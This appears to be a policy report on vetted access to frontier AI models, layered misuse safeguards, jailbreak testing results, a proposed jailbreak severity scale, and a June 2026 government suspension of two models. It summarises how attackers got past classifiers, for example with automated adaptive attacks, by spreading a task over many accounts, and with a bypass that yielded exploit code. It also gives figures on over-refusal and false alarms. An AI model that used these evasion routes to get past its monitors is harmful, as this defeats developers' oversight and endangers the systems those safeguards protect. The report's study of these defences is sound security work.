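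| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with a further approval |

Red gives users much more help with advanced cyber requests than Blue does. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out such requests, which included getting around a login and combining several flaws into one attack. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model used for Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses, whereas OpenAI trained a separate model for Red to refuse less. Blue can still help with everyday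 defensive work, which this test did not measure.

Reviewers consider an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Approved users must not resell access or build it into a product for their own customers. Approved accounts are worth stealing, so other rules protect them. Since September, individuals have had to use a hardware security key, a small physical device that makes it harder to take over an account with a stolen password. Companies approved for GPT-6 Cyber can connect only from internet addresses they have registered.

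OpenAI has also grown more selective. In August it offered both tiers to approved individuals, but by late November an individual could apply only for Blue. When GPT-6 Cyber came out on 5 November, only a small number of customers could use it at first (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). Anthropic had moved from a hand-picked list to open applications. The two companies' schemes were very different at the start but are now fairly similar. Both make limited tools easy to get and strictly review access to the most dangerous ones.

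### Biology

A model that refuses biology questions creates the same need for vetted access. Anthropic's Fable 5 can block requests about biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity and pass them to a less capable model (Forrester, *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*).

A developer deciding which biologists to admit could start with the laboratories and people the Federal Select Agent Program has already approved. But that list covers only about 9,000 people, and most biologists never handle anthrax or anything similar. For everyone else, the developer could ask a university or company to confirm the project and unlock only the help that project needs, so an approved cancer researcher would not automatically get help with making viruses more contagious.

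### Why most refusals are mistakes

In an invented example, 1,000,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. An identity check catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the honest ones.

The check stops 95 attackers and lets 5 in. It also refuses 19,998 honest people, or 2% of the 999,900 who apply. Of the 20,093 refusals, only 95 are correct, which is less than 0.5%. The check has a low error rate for both groups, but honest applicants outnumber attackers so heavily that most refusals are mistakes.

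In the American thalidomide programme, 72 women had positive pregnancy tests, and 69 of the results were false. Doctors could identify the false results by investigating further. An AI company that treats a failed check as final never learns which applicants it wrongly refused.

Suppose the company also examines the purpose of everyone who passes the identity check. This second check catches 80% of the remaining attackers and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest applicants. Only 1 attacker now gets in, but the number of honest people refused rises to almost 69,000.

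Suppose the company adds a separate tier for the most dangerous tools, which only 20,000 of the honest applicants need but all 100 attackers want. The company checks the purpose only of applicants to that tier, and those who fail keep their basic access.

| Scheme | Honest people refused all access | Honest people refused only the strongest tools | Attackers with basic access only | Attackers with the strongest tools |
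|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check, one tier | 19,998 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Identity and purpose checks, one tier | 68,993 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Purpose check for the top tier only | 19,998 | 980 | 4 | 1 |

The tiered scheme keeps the strongest tools from attackers as effectively as checking everyone's purpose does, and it refuses far fewer honest people. Refusals in the top tier are also more often correct. The two checks there together turn away 99 attackers and 1,380 honest applicants, so nearly 7% of refusals are correct, and a company could have a person review all 1,479.

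If a company can catch attackers after admitting them, it can use a looser identity check. Suppose 100 attackers and about a million honest people apply. A strict check admits 5 attackers and wrongly refuses about 20,000 honest people, while a looser one admits 20 attackers and refuses about 5,000 honest people. If monitoring then catches half of the remaining attackers each month, 5 are left after two months. The looser check is a good trade if attackers need months to do serious harm, but not if they can do it in an afternoon. Monitoring is also fallible, and the company has to watch every honest user.

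The example leaves out people who try again. If refused attackers can return under new names, and each attempt has the same 5% chance of success, about 14 of the 100 will get in within three attempts. The errors may also be linked. Someone who has taken over a real security company's account will probably pass both the identity check and the purpose check, so the second check adds much less protection than it would if the errors were independent.

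### Who gets left out

In June, about 200 organisations had joined Glasswing, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026), a process that favours those that can afford lobbyists.

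Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that selective access will hold back start-ups and divide countries into those with frontier AI and those without. Even when developers widen access, he expects small firms and foreign governments to get limited products while a few large companies get the full model. He accepts that the security concerns are real, and adds that running a frontier model takes scarce chips, so developers would have to ration access even if nobody misused it.

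Others object mainly to the secrecy. Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026) quotes Justin Beals, who runs the compliance company Strike Graph. He supports a controlled release but says "opacity is not a security strategy".

The best defence of the early lists of approved customers is that when Apple or Microsoft repairs its software, small businesses get the repairs without applying for access themselves. If a developer can supervise only 50 customers, it is therefore reasonable to start with the makers of software that 100 million people depend on. This becomes less reasonable over time, because hospitals and water companies also run obscure software that no large company maintains.

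Developers have tried to reach smaller users in other ways. Open-source maintainers, who look after free software used across much of the world, often work unpaid. OpenAI said in April that it had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects with free security scans. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October, it began offering free scans to open-source projects, along with a programme that sends engineers to help defend power grids and water systems (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers need much less vetting for a scan than for access to the model, because the developer keeps control of the model and gives them a list of flaws.

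Small companies can also get some of the benefit through security products they already buy. Anthropic has made Mythos 5 available through other companies' tools, and OpenAI has a partner programme for vendors that want to build its models into their products. This helps a school with no security staff, but not a start-up that wants to compete with those vendors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest security companies, were among Glasswing's launch partners.

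Academics and independent researchers have fewer options. OpenAI made some exceptions for individuals, but most can apply only for Blue, which barely changed the results on OpenAI's test of advanced requests. Researchers often find flaws that vendors would prefer to ignore, so requiring researchers to have a company's backing could prevent some work that benefits the public. A university or an established research group could instead vouch for them and take responsibility for supervising their use.

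Foreign users' access depends on governments as well as developers. Glasswing's June expansion covered more than 15 countries and admitted a few undisclosed Indian organisations (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*). Ten days later, a US order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out, including Americans (Anthropic, 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*). An access condition that nobody can check quickly may therefore block the people it was meant to favour.

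A developer can easily fix some of the unfairness by publishing its criteria, deciding within a set time, giving reasons and letting a different reviewer hear appeals. Detailed reasons could help attackers prepare a better application, but telling an honest applicant that a document is missing reveals very little.

Wrongful refusals can also reduce safety. Abroms and colleagues warned that iPLEDGE's requirements might push patients to buy isotretinoin online without a prescription, where nobody would test or counsel them. A security researcher who gives up on an application can likewise turn to an open-weight model, whose use nobody monitors.

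## Monitoring use and blocking misuse

An approved customer may turn dishonest, or a thief may take over the account. Public versions of a model need even more protection, because developers do little vetting of their users. Anthropic's Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, is a well-documented example. It is the same model as Mythos 5, which only vetted customers can use, but with more safeguards.

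### The layers of protection

The first layer is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports tests of such requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, from violence to child safety. With no other safeguards, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to about 97% of them. It refused only 0.03% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, so this layer rarely gets in honest users' way. But a 3% failure rate is high for a model that can write working cyberattacks. The tests also used single requests, while a determined attacker will keep trying.

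Classifiers are the second layer. For cyber misuse, a small program called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It sends anything suspicious to a larger classifier, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most of Anthropic's products, a blocked request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. This way, honest users usually still get an answer, and attackers get no more help than Opus 4.8 would give them.

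Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. Its classifiers are meant to block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water plant. They are also meant to block high-risk dual-use work, such as breaking into a network, which professional testers do every day with permission. They allow much of the low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning public systems, and are meant to allow all benign work, such as fixing known flaws.

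The third layer is a review of stored conversations, which can reveal a pattern that no single request would show. The review happens too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it gives the developer new examples for training its classifiers.

If the review finds misuse, the developer can limit, suspend or close the account. Most people who trigger an alarm are honest, so in a doubtful case the developer can sensibly start by removing only the strongest tools and asking the customer to explain. A clear case, such as an attack in progress, justifies closing the account at once.

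The last layer is reporting to the authorities. A blocked user can move to another company's model, but the authorities can still investigate them. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to give it threat reports before publishing them. A mistaken report to the police can do far more harm than a mistaken block, so a person should review the evidence before the company names a customer.

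### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block both the requests it considers dangerous and a band of requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this band a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because many of them unblock only one narrow behaviour. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may only get help that was probably harmless anyway, such as finding a flaw that other models can also find. More serious jailbreaks unblock a specific harmful task. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful tasks, and a wide margin does little to contain it.

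The following example uses invented numbers to show the drawback of a wider margin. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Margin | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Extra harmless requests blocked per extra harmful one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10,000 | 100 | – |
| Wide | 100,000 | 20 | 1,125 |
| Very wide | 500,000 | 5 | About 26,700 |

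The last step catches only 15 more harmful requests a day and causes 400,000 more false alarms. If each false alarm wastes 10 cents of somebody's time, catching one more harmful request costs about $2,700. That is worth paying if the request would have led to an attack on a hospital, but not if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. False alarms can also cost much more than 10 cents, for instance when they delay a security team during an attack.

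The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that roughly 5% of ordinary queries set off Fable 5's safeguards. He thought this was acceptable because the practical alternative was using Opus for everything.

Anthropic has since reduced the false alarms. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. Many of these switches had involved everyday questions, such as how to read a lab result. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had chosen a wider cyber margin because the new model was more capable, but still expected fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

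### How well the safeguards hold

No developer can expect to block every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible attack. Developers can still make attacks slow and resource-intensive, which gives developers time to notice them.

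By that measure, the best safeguards improved a great deal in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But Computer Weekly reported that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the better-protected one.

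Attackers' methods improved too. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had several groups attack its cyber safeguards. Some of them attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards added.

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
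| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with added safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns for each short task | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
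| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with added safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack | One working attack on the Firefox browser, but no universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

The bug bounties probably make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Participants could not automate their attacks through the developers' programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, and real attackers could do both. The institute's result is more troubling, since its testers got answers to single questions within hours. They could not yet complete long attacks reliably when the model was released, but they were still testing. The institute also warned that its short test did not show how Fable 5 compared with other models.

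The speed of detection also matters. Anthropic ran 410 attempts to exploit flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of them, but only after an average of 27 turns, so an attacker might get useful work done before being flagged.

Other developers' safeguards can be much weaker. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four companies' models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 with expert guidance. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field.

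Of the random attacks, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With expert guidance, the numbers rose to 385 and 231. None of the attacks was universal against Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues estimated that an attacker using their tools could find a universal jailbreak for $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. For the other two models, the cost would probably exceed $14,000, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

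These results do not show that the two stronger models are secure. Even if none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which can be much more effective.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) included such attacks. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, had another AI model attack three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests on subjects ranging from hate speech to malware. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. Fixed attacks written in advance almost never worked on the two models they were tried on. Two other, more flexible methods, which Franco used on all three models, succeeded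 in 2.72% of attempts against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1.

The newest model therefore did worst. Franco used a different attacking model against it, which may explain some of the gap, but Anthropic's own tests also found that the version 5.1 model gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, which is compatible with Franco's results because many of Franco's requests concerned lesser harms that the strictest classifiers do not cover. Franco concludes that robustness does not steadily improve from one version to the next, so developers need to repeat the tests for each new version.

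### Scoring a jailbreak

Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports. The same week, a different reported bypass led to the model's suspension. Companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious either case was.

Anthropic is drafting a scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four points:

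- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0, whatever its other scores are. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it.

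Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would now be level 0 because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

The company has promised a specific response only to the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to cripple a power grid. It would start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak was that severe. The other responses in this table are suggestions.

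| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0, informational | Record it and explain the decision to the person who reported it |
| 1, low | Fix it in the next routine update |
| 2, medium | Fix it within weeks, and search stored conversations for other people using it |
| 3, high | Fix it within days, and warn the government and other developers |
| 4, critical | Start blocking it immediately, and withdraw the affected capability if the block fails |

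Adding up the scores can produce odd rankings. Suppose each of the four criteria is scored from 0 to 4 and counts equally. A secret jailbreak that only experts could use, but that helped them with every kind of attack, would score 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. A well-known trick that gave anyone slight help with a few tasks might score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. A hostile government would much rather have the secret jailbreak. Reviewers could correct the ranking by raising that jailbreak's level, but the result would then depend more on their judgement than on the formula.

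Resilient Cyber points out other problems, drawing on experience with CVSS, a 10-point scale for the severity of software flaws. A severity score does not show whether anybody is exploiting the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using the scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. The danger of a jailbreak also depends on where a company uses the model, since a jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do much less damage than a jailbroken agent that controls the company's servers. AI companies would also be maintaining the scale used to judge their own products, so Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards group to run it.

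Scoring a jailbreak by the capability it adds beyond other available tools creates another problem. If one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models get lower scores because attackers already have an alternative. These scores are a fair estimate of the harm each jailbreak adds, but they could leave several companies with weak safeguards and no jailbreak rated as serious enough to fix.

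### Misuse across several accounts, and the cost to privacy

An attacker can split a project into requests that each look harmless. The safeguards may still catch this if the requests come in a single conversation. The testing company 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past Fable 5's classifiers and failed, partly because the classifiers detected the overall pattern once enough pieces had appeared.

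If the attacker spreads the pieces over 20 accounts, each conversation may contain too few for the operator to recognize the misuse. The operator then has to connect the accounts, perhaps through payment details, internet addresses or similar wording.

When an attacker uses several companies' models, nobody sees everything the attacker is doing. Someone whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok, or do the suspicious parts of the work on a downloaded model that no company monitors. Developers could warn each other about suspicious customers, but a mistaken warning might shut an honest person out of every major model.

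Finding these patterns also requires keeping records of what people ask. Anthropic stores all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It says that it will not train models on these records, that it logs every time an employee looks at them, and that it deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases.

Even with those limits, the records are sensitive. They may include patients' details or a law firm's strategy. Records from approved security teams may describe unrepaired flaws that a thief could exploit. Some customers will avoid the risk by moving to an open-weight model.

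Thirty days is also too short to catch some attacks. If an attacker works slowly over three months, the operator can see only about a third of the requests at any time. A reasonable compromise would be to delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep flagged ones for longer. Software could do the first search, and the operator could require employees to give a reason before opening a customer's records.

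### What an outside judge should ask to see

A regulator or a large customer should ask for at least four figures.

The first is the miss rate, or the share of harmful attempts that succeed. Skilled outsiders should measure it, using attacks they can adapt as they go. They should test tasks the model can do with its safeguards off, because otherwise an incompetent model may look safe. Anthropic chose its cyber tasks with this in mind. The judge also needs to know how many hours the testers spent, since a day without a jailbreak is much weaker evidence than a month without one.

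The false-alarm rate should be measured on real traffic and should count requests that a weaker model answered instead. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests when used without special instructions, far below Mowshowitz's 5%. One likely reason is that a request passed to Opus does not count as a refusal if Opus answers it. An average can also hide large differences between users, since a 5% rate might mean that most people never see a block while biologists see one every hour.

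Time to detect should be measured from the first harmful request to the first alarm, with a separate figure for how long the developer then takes to act on the account. The judge could check these figures by opening test accounts that imitate attackers, including some who work slowly or in groups, without telling the monitoring staff which accounts are tests.

The time to fix a jailbreak should be measured from a credible report to a working repair. After the government order in June 2026, Anthropic took at most 18 days to produce a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. The judge should try variations of the original attack and measure the false-alarm rate again, because a developer can fix a jailbreak quickly by blocking more requests of every kind.

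## A worked case: the ban and return of two AI models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and the company turned them off for everyone. Eighteen days later the government lifted the order in return for promises about testing and reporting. American encryption policy took decades to make a similar shift from preventing access to managing it. Officials acted much faster in 2026, but they improvised the process.

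### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, its less restricted version, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

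Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the problem with the White House by phone.

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the models. According to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes, and cited a national security threat without giving details. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export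 controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denied that Anthropic ever refused a fix. Both accounts could be mostly true if Anthropic refused to withdraw the models before seeing the evidence.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5's users lost access by about 10 p.m.

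Some news accounts miscount what followed. The dated letters and announcements give this sequence:

| Dates | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Open to the public | Open to a small number of partners |
| 12–26 June | Closed to all customers | Closed to all customers |
| 26–30 June | Still closed | Open to approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | Open to the public again | Open to approved US organisations, with talks under way about other partners |

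### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government never published its evidence. Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that, on the day of the order, an official said the models had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their own defences, which might take a few weeks. This is the adaptation buffer argument applied to the government's own computers. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

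Officials also worried that someone in China might already have access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. They reportedly suspected that one of Anthropic's partners, a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China.

Anthropic replied that the Amazon researchers had found nothing special. It tested older and weaker models and found that many of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration exploiting one of the flaws. A company source added that the flaws were already known and repaired (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

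Many outside experts agreed with the company. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The letter had more than 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that models of this class were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, as SC Media reports. They feared that American developers would stop building tools that help defenders. They also asked for open rule-making and for enforcement that gives companies time to fix a problem, according to Defense One (2026).

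Anthropic and the government had no reviewer whom both trusted. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the bypass and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders, because the bypass used the same ability they need to repair their code. According to Kahn, an unnamed source said that asking Moussouris may have made matters worse, because officials considered her a "radical Democrat".

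On the reported bypass, the evidence favours Anthropic. Its claim is easy to test, and Stamos reached the same conclusion after reading an analysis of Amazon's research. The order also did not stop attackers from using Kimi K2.7. But Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in one report, so it does not show what a more persistent attacker could have got from Fable 5, and British government testers had obtained answers to single harmful questions within hours. The comparison is also irrelevant to whether somebody in China was using Mythos. If that was the main worry, the government needed to investigate one partner's account, and a better filter on Fable 5 would not have helped.

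### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something that previously didn't require one. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chipmakers about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department had never sent one that covered every foreign national in the world.

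The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the order in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- **Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had not used this power before.
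- **The military-intelligence rule**, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis. But that rule is about particular countries, while the order applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Russian spy.

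Treating remote use as an export was an even bigger step. An export normally means that a foreigner receives something, such as a chip, a program's source code or technical information. Someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers. BIS had said in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that such use is not an export. Even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had covered model weights but not the use of a model.

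Mayer Brown also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence than the three opinions, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same ability and who would decide when to restore access. In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the kind of letter used for the order did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based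 on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. The California company makes software for lawyers and employs developers who live in Canada. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and that no existing export category covers access to a hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers note in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court therefore ruled on whether using a hosted model counts as an export, and the government could try the same approach again.

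### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic's technical staff talked with officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list included more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

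Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Thomas and colleagues, who saw the letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. For models that advance national security capabilities, it would give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to work with the government's testers. It also promised computing power for government testing and research, and a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. These promises are voluntary, but the company asked for binding rules that would apply equally to every frontier developer.

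Anthropic announced only one change to Fable 5 itself, a new classifier that almost always blocks the Amazon technique but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic has not said how many more, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change affects users. Moussouris was wrong that Anthropic could not block the technique, but right that blocking it would make the model less useful to people repairing their own code.

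The security benefit was probably small, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws in Anthropic's tests.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. It showed the government its plans and the model's abilities before the release. At officials' request, it limited the initial release on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. About 20 customers had approval, and OpenAI did not name them publicly, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

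OpenAI had reason to be cautious. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest version, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack. Sol had not built a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below its "Critical" level. OpenAI had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

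The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the government had approved a wide release, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

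A White House official denied any approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and pointing to the executive order of 2 June, which makes government testing voluntary. But at the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's process. A developer that had just seen its main rival lose two products in an evening would probably feel obliged to comply with a request from the same department.

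OpenAI's customers still fared much better than Anthropic's. The government asked for limits before the public release, so most people did not lose a tool they were already using. Axios reported that some early testers did lose access, including Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot company T3 Chat. The main harm was a 13-day delay for everyone outside the chosen group. Critics called the choice of "trusted" companies unfair and opaque, and that complaint applied equally to the list for Mythos 5.

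### How good a transition was it?

Fable 5 was already under managed access before the ban. Anthropic hosted the model, filtered requests and kept records of its use. The government prevented access for 18 days and then restored almost the same arrangement, adding itself as a supervisor. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, likewise concludes that the models' return largely reset the market to where it had been.

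Hosting made both the ban and its reversal possible. Anthropic withdrew the models from customers worldwide in less than five hours. Returning Mythos 5 in stages was sensible, since organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure got access first. CAISI could test the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already held that view before 12 June, it is hard to see why one narrow bypass justified a complete shutdown.

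Nationality was a poor test of danger. As written, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring Anthropic's foreign engineers from working on the repair. It cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models at the time. It also undercut the administration's own programme for selling American AI to allies, described in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason to build their own AI, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

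The order was also too broad because it took Mythos 5 away from all its vetted users. The bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic had deliberately given these users a model with fewer safeguards. Removing their access made sense only if officials distrusted the vetting.

The most important missing fact was whether Fable 5 gave an attacker anything new. Anthropic announced on the night of the order that GPT-5.5 could do the same work, so a first comparison took hours, not weeks. Officials had little reason to rely on the company's word, but they could have asked CAISI to repeat the test. A government that had prepared for such a report could have done the following on the first day:

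1. Give Anthropic the full report in confidence, and have government testers reproduce the result.
2. Run the same tests on several weaker models that the public can already use.
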